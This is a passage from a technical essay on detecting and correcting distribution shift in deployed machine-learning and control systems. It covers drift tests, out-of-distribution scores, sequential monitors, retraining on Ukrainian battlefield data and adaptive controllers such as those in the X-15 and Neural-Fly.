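If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3, or 1.0. If all three averages are 0.8, MMD² is zero. To judge significance, the software pools the inputs, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original. MMD can detect differences that averages miss, for example when a replacement camera gives the same average brightness but more contrast.

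Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They altered between 10% and 100% of the test images, then measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. Because an image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, most of the methods first reduced it to a shorter list of numbers.

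The best method overall used the classifier's confidence scores as that list. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each score and divided the 5% by the number of scores to limit false alarms from running many tests. The table shows how often it detected various changes.

| Change to the test images | 20 images (%) | 200 images (%) | 1,000 images (%) | 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
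| Heavy random noise | 27 | 67 | 87 | 100 |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 0 | 40 | 70 | 93 |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 50 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| Fewer images of one class | 0 | 7 | 40 | 70 |

The fifth row is a prior shift, which was detected less than half the time even with 1,000 images. MMD did about as well as the separate tests overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. Their result is convenient for developers, because a classifier already in service can supply the scores for the test. But different images can produce the same scores, so a shift can change the images without changing the scores. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to happen rarely by accident, and they offered no defence against an opponent who caused it deliberately.

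These tests also assume independent inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues left sequential data for future work. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 video frames cover 33 seconds, probably on one stretch of road. Those frames would look different from a training set covering a whole country, even if the training set included that road.

### Scores for single inputs

A vehicle may have to react to a single strange image instead of waiting for 1,000. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. Many methods calculate this score from a trained network without retraining it, as *SABRE* (2026) explains in a review of earlier work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 such methods.

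The simplest score is the network's highest softmax confidence, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. This score fails whenever the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as in the earlier three-class example, where an object that matched every class poorly still got 99% confidence.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, and T is an adjustable constant, often 1. In that example, the good match, with raw scores of 8, 3 and 2, has an energy of about −8.0, and the bad match, with raw scores of −2, −7 and −8, has an energy of about +2.0. A threshold between these energies would flag only the bad match. But an unfamiliar input can also produce high raw scores. In the earlier example of inputs clustered around −2 and 2, suppose the raw scores for the two classes are 0 and 5x. The energy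 is then about −10 at x = 2, in the middle of a training cluster, and −50 at x = 10, far from any training example, so the distant input appears more familiar.

Mahalanobis distance would catch that input. It uses the features h, the numbers a network calculates just before its raw scores, and measures how far they are from the nearest class average μ_k:

M = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_k)

The matrix Σ contains the variances and correlations of the features within classes, so the formula has the same form as the innovation test. If x is the only feature and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, M is 256 at x = 10 and 1 at x = 2.5. However, training favors features that separate the known classes. A new vehicle may differ from a tank only in ways these features don't capture, and its features will then be close to those of a tank.

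Measuring ensemble disagreement requires several networks, usually trained from different random starting points. If five networks give "truck" confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, their average is 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.35. If all five give 0.58, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The first case suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, while the second suggests that the image is ambiguous. However, all five networks may learn the same shortcut, such as recognising tanks by the grass under them, and agree on the wrong label. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

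Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores from a network trained to separate known classes are inherently flawed as measures of unfamiliarity. The network can be uncertain about a familiar object, such as a known truck half hidden by a tree, and a familiar object can also have unusual features. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove this mismatch. The scores can still be useful, but a developer who wants to detect unfamiliar vehicles should test whether the scores identify them, rather than assume that uncertainty means unfamiliarity.

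### Benchmark results

Benchmarks usually report how often a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average of 89% for an older method, OpenMax, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, OpenMax still misclassified 34% of the other. That error was 23% when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits and 48% when they came from CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. The paper's new method has a competitive average but is not the best on every dataset.

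These results may not apply to military sensors. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both confidence and distance scores do worse when all the training data come from one narrow field, such as satellite images, and that standard benchmarks do not show this because their training images are varied. *SABRE* also questions whether a detector that does well on a benchmark will do equally well in use. For radar target recognition, *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) points out that developers usually set the threshold using a few test samples, and that this threshold becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown target appear.

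A useful detector also has to accept familiar objects in slightly different conditions. If a classifier can still recognise a truck in light fog, flagging every such image would only create needless alarms. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compared nearly 40 methods, found that detecting unfamiliar objects while accepting familiar ones in changed conditions was a significant challenge for all the approaches of the time.

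For learned controllers, how hard a change is to detect depends on what has gone wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulation of a Moon landing. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A detector that measured how common each state was did best at finding a stuck actuator. Delayed observations were harder to interpret, probably because each one looks normal and only its timing is wrong, as with the images from Ingenuity's camera.

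### The alarm burden

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one image can be unmanageable for video. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate per frame produces 18 false alarms a minute (0.01 × 30 × 60). Some benchmarks, including *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), set the threshold using familiar data, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of it. Rejecting the other 5% would cause 90 false alarms a minute at the same frame rate.

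Most alarms would also be false, as with the rare drones. If one frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, a 1% false-alarm rate means fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. An operator would have no time for anything else if they investigated every alarm, but would miss the real ones if they ignored them. To limit false alarms to one a day, the rate would have to be about one in 2.6 million frames.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be one in a million, which works out to about one every nine hours. But neighbouring frames are alike, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

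Repeating a batch test makes a false alarm more likely. A fleet manager who runs an independent two-sample test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes.

### Sequential tests

Sequential tests are meant for continuous monitoring. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small departures that would not trigger an alarm individually. In its one-sided form,

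S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal conditions. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up in S_t. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a shift raises the average of x from 0 to 1. The sum then grows by about 0.5 per reading, so with h at 5 the alarm goes off after about 10 readings. In normal conditions, false alarms are about 940 readings apart. A simpler rule that flags any reading above 3 would give a false alarm about every 740 readings and take an average of 44 to detect the same shift.

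At 30 readings a second, a gap of 940 readings between false alarms lasts only half a minute. Doubling h to 10 increases the gap to about 80 minutes but only doubles the detection delay, to about 20 readings. These figures assume independent readings with a normal distribution, and correlated readings can cause many more false alarms. CUSUM also requires an accurate value for the average under normal conditions. If drift raises the average by less than k, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm may take a very long time.

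A conformal test martingale does not need a particular distribution. It assumes that normal data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe it as betting against that assumption:

1. Give each new item a strangeness score, such as the size of the prediction error.
2. Calculate a p-value, the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. In normal conditions, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
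3. Bet on the p-value before seeing it. A bet that it will be small multiplies the money by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches c times the starting amount.

Each bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − p. In normal conditions, p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so this factor averages exactly 1 and the bettor can't expect to make money. If a fault makes prediction errors so large that p is about 0.025 each time, each bet multiplies the money by 1.475, and the total passes 100 times the original amount after 12 items. Practical versions spread the money over several bets because the direction of the change is unknown.

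The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If M_t is the money after t items,

P(M_t/M₀ ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With c at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise false alarms within seconds. But the guarantee would not apply if every frame counted as a separate item, because neighbouring video frames are not exchangeable.

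The martingale can also miss a shift that was present from the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a classifier trained when one class made up 25% of the data and used when it made up 75%. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The martingale did not detect the shift when it was given only data from after the change, because those items resembled one another. Even with 100 items from before the change, it missed the shift in many of the 50 runs. Equipment sent straight to a new region could have this problem unless its monitor kept calibration data from the old conditions.

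### Harmless shifts and concept shifts

A detected shift may not affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles up to 175 degrees and tested it on the remaining angles. Their shift tests correctly reported a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to come from a random split. The chance of such a large difference arising by accident was about one in four billion. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this shift did not reduce accuracy either.

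Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than raising an alarm over a harmless one. A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of inputs, so a test that uses only inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm before and after the shift. If the test's false-alarm rate is 5%, it will raise an alarm 5% of the time after the shift too, and neither more inputs nor a better formula can improve on that.

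A controller may be able to detect a concept shift from the results of its actions. A loaded ship turns more slowly than an empty one, so the autopilot's next readings differ from what a model of the empty ship predicts. A target classifier gets no such feedback from classifying a building.

Some algorithms try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for all complex real-world shifts. None of them could detect a loss of accuracy from a pure concept shift, because it would change the correct labels without changing the distribution of inputs.

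### Tracking the loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose monitoring the loss, the cost of each error, instead of the inputs. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average, called the risk, is then the error rate. Before deployment, developers calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk in the original conditions. During use, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound L_t on the average risk so far, and raises an alarm if

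L_t > U + ε

where ε is the largest increase the user is willing to tolerate. Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower one remains valid however often the monitor checks it. If the two bounds have error probabilities of 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and ε was 5 points. A classifier with a measured error rate of 10% would therefore trigger an alarm only when there was strong evidence that its error rate in use was above 17.5%. This prevents alarms about small changes, but it also allows a real increase of several points to go unreported.

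The method separated harmful changes from harmless ones in a test on altered handwritten digits. Moving a digit within the image was the one change that consistently harmed the network, though it looks trivial to a person. In a test on photographs with three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently caused harm.

The method's main drawback is that it needs correct answers, though these can come late and cover only some of the inputs. If analysts check only the objects that the software flags as targets, the average will never include the targets the software misses. An operator could avoid this by having analysts check a random sample of inputs, but this takes time and may be impossible in a war.

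An average over the whole period can also react slowly. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 images with a 10% error rate, then starts getting half of new images wrong. The running average takes about 2,300 more images to pass 17.5%, and a monitor that allows for chance variation needs even more. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, so that one of them begins close to the change. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits the average frequency of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

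*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting an increase in risk depends inversely on the size of the increase, so the most harmful changes are the quickest to detect. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also monitors risk while limiting false alarms, and is designed to shorten the delay.

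### Weighted martingales

WATCH combines a monitor for inputs with one for prediction errors. An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm even for a harmless covariate shift, so WATCH gives each calibration example a weight proportional to

w(x) = g(x)/f(x)

where f(x) is how common input x was originally and g(x) is how common it is now. If tight bends are five times as common as they were in training, each tight bend in the calibration data counts five times. A large steering error on a tight bend then looks less strange, because the reweighted data contain more errors like it.

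The system estimates these weights during use, after the input monitor has detected a change. Comparing the two monitors helps to identify the kind of shift:

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that the weights account for |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

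The last row of the table is reliable only if the input monitor is sensitive enough to detect a covariate shift. If the monitor misses one, the table wrongly indicates a concept shift.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs in stages. When the change was slight and more than half of the images were unaltered, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. When the change was strongest and only 30% of the images were unaltered, the weighted martingale also raised an alarm.

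WATCH, which uses a weighted martingale, was also tested on simulated concept shifts in three datasets. On medical spending data, it took an average of 116 items to detect the shift, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. On data about superconductors, it took 173, compared with 803. These results differ from the earlier finding that martingales miss harmful shifts, probably in large part because WATCH starts with labelled calibration data from the old conditions. The types of shift were also different.

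Like loss tracking, WATCH's error monitor needs to know the correct answers. Its guarantee also requires that the next item not depend on the order of the earlier ones, given what those items were. The first four versions of the paper left out this assumption, and Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample to their original theorem. They say their experiments are unaffected because the setting they tested meets the condition. Video from a moving vehicle generally would not meet it, since the next frame depends mostly on the latest one.

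### What detectors cannot learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether training can produce a detector that works for any unfamiliar input. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the full set of theorems. They consider unfamiliar inputs from classes that were absent in training. Detection is learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

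Let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The total risk of a detector h is

R(h) = (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Learnability requires that the lowest possible R equal the sum of the two terms when each is made as low as possible separately. Accepting everything makes R_in zero, and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the lowest possible total would also have to be zero.

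Learning the best detector from training data alone is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of new vehicles produce the same radar images as 20% of known ones. If α is the proportion of vehicles that are new, accepting these images gives a total risk of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is therefore better when new vehicles are rare, and rejecting is better when they are common. The training data contain no new vehicles, so the system cannot learn from them which choice is better. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detection can sometimes be learnable despite an overlap if α is known in advance.

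Fang and colleagues proved that even without the overlap, detection can be unlearnable for the kinds of rule that neural networks normally represent if the number of possible inputs is infinite. For one common type of network, detection in this setting is learnable only if that number is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image can take about 10^7,398 different forms, so meeting it is of little practical help.

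Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even with no restriction on the type of rule and no fixed limit on the amount of training data. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and without further assumptions an unfamiliar input could lie in any of them.

Detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. With enough examples, it will wrongly reject very few familiar inputs. Detection is also possible when the probability distributions are sufficiently smooth, provided that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

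These theorems describe the worst case and do not imply that a particular detector will miss snow or a moved camera. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well because benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. An opponent has a reason to remove that separation by making a new vehicle look as much like a known one as possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. Gradual changes are hard to detect even without an opponent. When fog thickens slowly, for example, there is no distance τ between the last familiar image and the first unfamiliar one.

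## Correcting for changed conditions

Detecting a change in conditions does not make a fixed model more accurate. Engineers who know that conditions have changed can correct the model's inputs or outputs, train a new model, let the model adjust itself during use, or hand control to something else. These remedies need different information, and most can make matters worse when the change is one their designers did not expect.

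### Correcting the input or output

The most direct remedy is to measure the condition that the designers assumed. The underwater vehicle that misjudged its distance from the harbour wall used a fixed speed of sound. With a thermometer, its software could calculate the speed from the water temperature and remove most of the 3.4% error, much as gunners corrected a firing table for the day's weather. This method requires a sensor for the condition and a known relationship between the condition and the output. It fails if the measurement doesn't represent the whole path, for example if the water is warmer near the wall than at the hull, where the thermometer is. A thermometer also doesn't measure salinity, which changes the speed of sound.

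Recalibration compares the sensor with a known reference, so nobody has to know why the readings are wrong. Suppose the crew stops the vehicle exactly 100 metres from the wall and the sonar reads 103.4. That one reading does not show whether the sonar adds 3.4 metres to every distance or multiplies every distance by 1.034. If it multiplies, subtracting 3.4 metres from every reading gives the right distance at 100 metres, but at 20 metres the sonar reads 20.7 and the corrected distance is 17.3. A second reference at a different distance would show which error the sonar has. The reference must also be independent of the fault, unlike Newport's depth recorder for the Mark 14 torpedo.

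Developers can also correct the output. If only the frequency of each class has changed, the new odds for a label are

new odds = old odds × (odds in use / odds in training)

The camera that sorted drones from birds, trained on equal numbers of each, might give an object a 90% chance of being a drone, or odds of 9 to 1. At an airfield where one object in 100 is a drone, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or about 8%. The correction needs calibrated scores and a good estimate of the new frequency. If 20% of the objects were actually drones, the right figure would be 69%, and the camera would be dismissing objects that are more likely than not to be drones. The correction also does not help if the drones look different from those in training.

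### Spotting the fall of shot

Gunners have long corrected their aim by watching where shells land, which they call spotting. An observer reports the miss, and the crew moves the aim by the same amount in the opposite direction. This corrects the total error, whether it came from the wind, a worn barrel or a mistake in the firing table. It works only if the observer can see where the shell lands, the crew can fire again, and the error stays about the same from one shot to the next.

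It can also mistake random scatter for bias. Let each miss be b + e, where b is the constant bias and e is a random error with spread σ. If the crew corrects by the whole of the first miss, the next one is

(b + e₂) − (b + e₁) = e₂ − e₁

The correction removes the bias but makes the first shot's random error part of the aim. The typical miss is now √2σ, where σ is the gun's own scatter, or 41% more than the scatter alone. If the crew keeps making a full correction after every shot, it stays at √2σ however many shots they fire. Correcting by the average of n misses made with the same aim reduces it to σ√(1 + 1/n). For example, if the bias is 200 metres and the scatter is 50, the typical first miss is 206 metres. After a full correction from one shot it is 71 metres, and after a correction from the average of four it is 56.

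Averaging takes time, during which the wind may change. Observers also have to see the results, which the British at Coronel often could not. The method does not help when the first error causes an accident. If a vehicle hits a harbour wall, the collision reveals its distance error accurately, but too late to prevent the damage.

### Importance weighting

When developers can train the model again, they may be able to reuse the old data. Importance weighting gives each training example a weight equal to how much more common its input is in use than it was in training:

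w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x)

WATCH used the same ratio to adjust its calibration data. In training, the developers multiply each example's loss by its weight, because the weighted average over the training data then estimates the loss in use:

E_use[loss] = E_train[w(x) × loss]

The lane-keeping system was trained on motorways and then deployed on mountain roads. If tight bends made up 5% of the training data and 50% of the mountain roads, each tight bend in the training data gets a weight of 10 and each gentle one about 0.53. An error on a tight bend therefore counts 19 times as much as the same error on a gentle one.

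Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new conditions but not the correct answers for them. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the odds it gives that an input is new are an estimate of w(x).

The cost is that a few heavily weighted examples dominate the result. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted examples would be as informative:

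n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the mountain roads, 1,000 examples are worth about 190. The loss grows rapidly with the size of the shift. If the training inputs and the new ones both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are d apart, n examples are worth about n/exp(d²). At a distance of one standard deviation, 1,000 examples are worth about 368, and at two they are worth about 18. At three, about 8,100 examples are worth one.

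Weighting cannot correct for inputs that never occurred in training. If the training set has no examples with snow, there are none to weight more heavily. Weighting also works only if the correct answer for each input is unchanged, so it does not correct for concept shift. It may also have little effect on a large neural network, because a network that fits every training example exactly has zero loss under any set of weights.

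### Domain randomisation

Developers who don't know what conditions to expect can use domain randomisation, which trains a controller in a simulator whose properties change from run to run. The controller succeeds in training only if it can cope with the whole range of conditions. The method needs an adjustable simulator and a sensible choice of ranges, but no data from the new conditions.

A controller that must work across a range of conditions has to correct more cautiously. The camera mount described earlier turned by r times the angle its controller expected. If the controller commands a turn of g times the remaining error, the fraction left after each move is 1 − gr. If r is always 1, the best choice is g = 1, which removes the error in one move. If r can be anything from 0.5 to 3, that choice would double the error on every move when r = 3. The safest fixed value is g = 0.57, which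 leaves at most 71% of the error after each move. But on an ordinary mount with r = 1, it leaves 43% of the error after a single move, while g = 1 would leave none.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) make the same point about quadrotors (drones with four rotors). A controller that cannot tell which quadrotor it is flying has to choose the action that saves the least capable one, even when the aircraft it is flying could do better. Widening the ranges makes this worse, but narrowing them leaves more conditions outside the ranges. A wide range also doesn't help with a property the simulator lacks. For example, varying the friction of solid ground doesn't simulate ground that gives way.

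### Synthetic data

A simulator can also produce labelled images of things that are hard to photograph, such as another country's missiles seen from the side. Because it places each object in the image, it can label them correctly without an analyst.

Networks can learn to recognise signs of simulation instead of the object. If all the side views of missiles in the training data are artificial and all the other side views are real photographs, an unnaturally clean image is a perfect clue for "missile". Developers can reduce this risk by making artificial images of every class. It is harder for them to simulate disguises that nobody has thought of, such as car tyres on the wings of an aircraft, but real images can reveal such gaps.

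### Retraining on Ukraine's battlefield data

Retraining on field data replaces guesses about the new conditions with examples of them. It is the only training method that can correct a concept shift, and it can do so only if the field data is newly labeled. Developers then have to remove old examples whose labels the shift has made wrong, or the old and new data will contradict each other.

In 2026 Ukraine gave outsiders access to what is probably the largest collection of recent combat images. In January its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to let allies train their models on this data (The Independent, *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*). The same month, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian companies could train and validate algorithms. By 12 March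 a platform was ready for allies, and Fedorov said the data included millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*).

Britain signed an agreement on 24 August for access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform run by Ukraine's defence ministry. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that the platform holds about 5 million images and video frames, and that Ukraine keeps adding more. They show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, recorded by ordinary cameras and infrared sensors. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies may train models on the data without taking it out of Ukraine's protected system.

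Five million frames contain much less variety than the number suggests, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. The labels can also only cover vehicles that somebody noticed, so the best-hidden ones are likely to be missing. Ukraine's defence ministry says software trained on the data helps identify about 70% of enemy targets, a figure that UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* dates to 2025. The drone company director Ihor Matviyuk put automatic targeting at less than half, because of camouflage. The missing vehicles may partly explain this disagreement. The ministry's figure also leaves out the false-alarm rate.

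Antoniuk reports that the first British product is meant to protect military bases in Britain from protesters and people gathering intelligence, and that airports and prisons may follow. These sites have different backgrounds from a Ukrainian front line and a very different mix of people and vehicles. A model trained mainly on the Ukrainian images would face covariate and prior shift from its first day of use, and would need retraining on images from British sites.

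### The delay between collection and update

Footage has to reach a server, where people label it and developers retrain and check the model before sending the update to the equipment. Meanwhile, the opponent can change its paint pattern again. If a new pattern lasts P weeks and an update takes D weeks, the model is out of date for D/P of the time. For example, if a pattern lasts eight weeks and an update takes three, the model is out of date 38% of the time. If the opponent changed the pattern every three weeks, each update would arrive just as it became obsolete.

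UNITED24 Media describes technologies in Ukraine going from an idea to real-world testing within weeks, but there seems to be no public figure for how long it takes to get from new footage to an updated model on a drone.

The last step, getting the correction to deployed equipment, can be the slowest. In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Andreas Hellander, who runs the software company Scaleout, says that in its design a disconnected device keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. The device keeps working, but equipment under the heaviest jamming is the last to receive updates and to report new conditions. In 1991, a finished correction similarly reached the Patriot battery at Dhahran a day late.

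### Adaptive control with one parameter

Adaptive control avoids this delay by adjusting parameters during operation from measured error. The camera mount needs only one adjustable parameter, r̂, the controller's estimate of the response r. To turn the mount by a given angle, the controller divides the angle by r̂ and commands the result. If u is the commanded angle and m is the angle the mount actually turned, the update law is

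r̂ ← r̂ + γu(m − r̂u)

The bracket is the prediction error and γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a heavier camera reduces r from 1 to 0.5, γ is 0.1 and the controller commands a turn of 2 degrees. It predicts that the mount will turn 2 degrees, but the mount turns only 1, so r̂ falls from 1 to 0.8. Each such move multiplies the error in r̂ by 1 − γu², which here is 0.6. After five moves r̂ is 0.54, even though the controller was never given the camera's weight.

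The same formula shows how the method fails:

- With commands of 5 degrees instead of 2, the multiplier is −1.5. The first update takes r̂ from 1 to −0.25, and the controller would then turn the mount the wrong way. A gain that was safe for small movements is unstable for large ones.
- With no movement, u is 0 and the estimate never changes. The controller can learn only from movements that reveal the parameter, a requirement that engineers call persistent excitation.
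- If wind pushes the mount half a degree further on every move, the law treats the push as a stronger motor. With commands of 2 degrees, r̂ settles at 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the mount then turns into the wind, the controller predicts three times the real movement.

Engineers can prevent the first failure by dividing the gain by u². The third is harder to prevent because the law adjusts the same parameter whatever causes the error. A second parameter for the wind would help, but only if the mount moved in both directions often enough to separate the effects of the two parameters.

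### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. The aircraft broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

The X-15's control surfaces had much less effect in the thin air near the edge of space than in the thick air lower down. A controller therefore needed a high gain (a large surface movement for each degree of error) at high altitude and a low gain at lower altitude. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that adjusted the gain automatically. It kept the gain as high as it could and reduced it when it detected the small oscillation that appears near the limit of stability.

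According to NASA's history of the flight, an electrical disturbance from an experiment had degraded the controls during the climb. The X-15 drifted off its heading, and the accident board concluded that Adams had probably misread an instrument and may have had vertigo. The X-15 entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving but still high enough to recover.

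The MH-96 then began to oscillate in pitch, which prevented it from reducing its gain. In a standard atmosphere, the air at 19 kilometres, roughly where the aircraft broke up, is about 14 times as dense as at 36 kilometres. Because the X-15 was slowing down, the effect of its control surfaces increased by less than that, but still several times over. As with the camera mount, a gain that is right for a weak response makes the error grow when the response is strong. The pitching became violent, and the forces exceeded 15 times gravity.

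The controller's failure to adapt contributed to the accident but did not cause the spin. The aircraft's good record over 64 earlier flights did not prevent the accident. The method for choosing the gain was itself a model, based on the assumption that an oscillation would be small and would stop when the gain fell. A table listing the gain for each air pressure would not have depended on that assumption, but it would have needed a reliable pressure measurement in very thin air.

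### Neural-Fly

Modern adaptive controllers often combine a network trained in advance with a few parameters that change during flight. The California Institute of Technology's Neural-Fly is an influential example from 2022. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, wanted a quadrotor to follow a path accurately in wind it had not met before. They wrote the unexplained force on the aircraft as

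f = φ(x)a

where x describes its motion and attitude, φ is a neural network and a is a short list of coefficients. The network represents what different winds have in common, and the coefficients represent the present wind. The network's weights stay frozen in flight. Only the coefficients change, which makes the update fast enough to run inside the control loop.

To train the network, the team flew the quadrotor for two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. A second network was trained to identify the wind from the output of φ, and φ was penalised whenever it succeeded, so that the information about the wind moved into the coefficients. In flight, an update law adjusts the coefficients using the errors in the predicted force and the aircraft's position.

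The tests used a figure-of-eight course in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the fastest wind in training. The table shows the average distance from the intended path. The conventional controller corrects accumulated error slowly. L1 and INDI are established methods that estimate the unexplained force directly, without a learned model.

| Controller | No wind (cm) | 12.1 m/s (cm) | Varying wind (cm) |
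|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

In the strongest steady wind, adaptation without the network almost halved the conventional controller's error, and adding the network cut the remaining error by about a fifth. Most of the gain therefore came from adaptation itself. Neural-Fly's error still tripled between calm air and the strongest wind. The L1 controller, also adaptive, did hardly better than the conventional one in that wind, so knowing that a controller is adaptive is little help in predicting how it will perform in a given condition.

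Indoors, a camera system measured the aircraft's position to within about a centimetre. Outdoors, with satellite positioning, the average tracking error was 7.5 centimetres in a breeze of up to 17 kilometres per hour, about twice the indoor error in a similar wind. The breeze was within the training range, so only the indoor tests show how Neural-Fly performs in stronger winds than it was trained on.

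Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, criticise methods of this kind for assuming that every disturbance has the same structure as those in training. A sudden push or a swinging load may not fit any choice of coefficients. Their system predicts the force from a short history of the aircraft's motion and learns from randomly generated disturbances in a simulator. It then adds ordinary feedback on the part that the model gets wrong. If γ is now that unexplained part and L is the feedback gain, the error e in the estimated force follows

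de/dt = dγ/dt − Le

The effect of a constant mistake in the learned model therefore shrinks toward zero, however large the mistake is. If the mistake grows steadily by 2 newtons per second and L is 10 per second, the remaining error is 0.2 newtons. Raising L would reduce this error but amplify sensor noise.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Legged robots need to adapt quickly because a bad step can make them fall. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in two stages, entirely in simulation.

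1. The simulator varied the load, friction, motor strength and terrain. The walking policy received these properties, which an encoder network compressed from 17 numbers to eight. The encoder and the policy learned together, so the eight numbers came to describe whatever mattered for walking.
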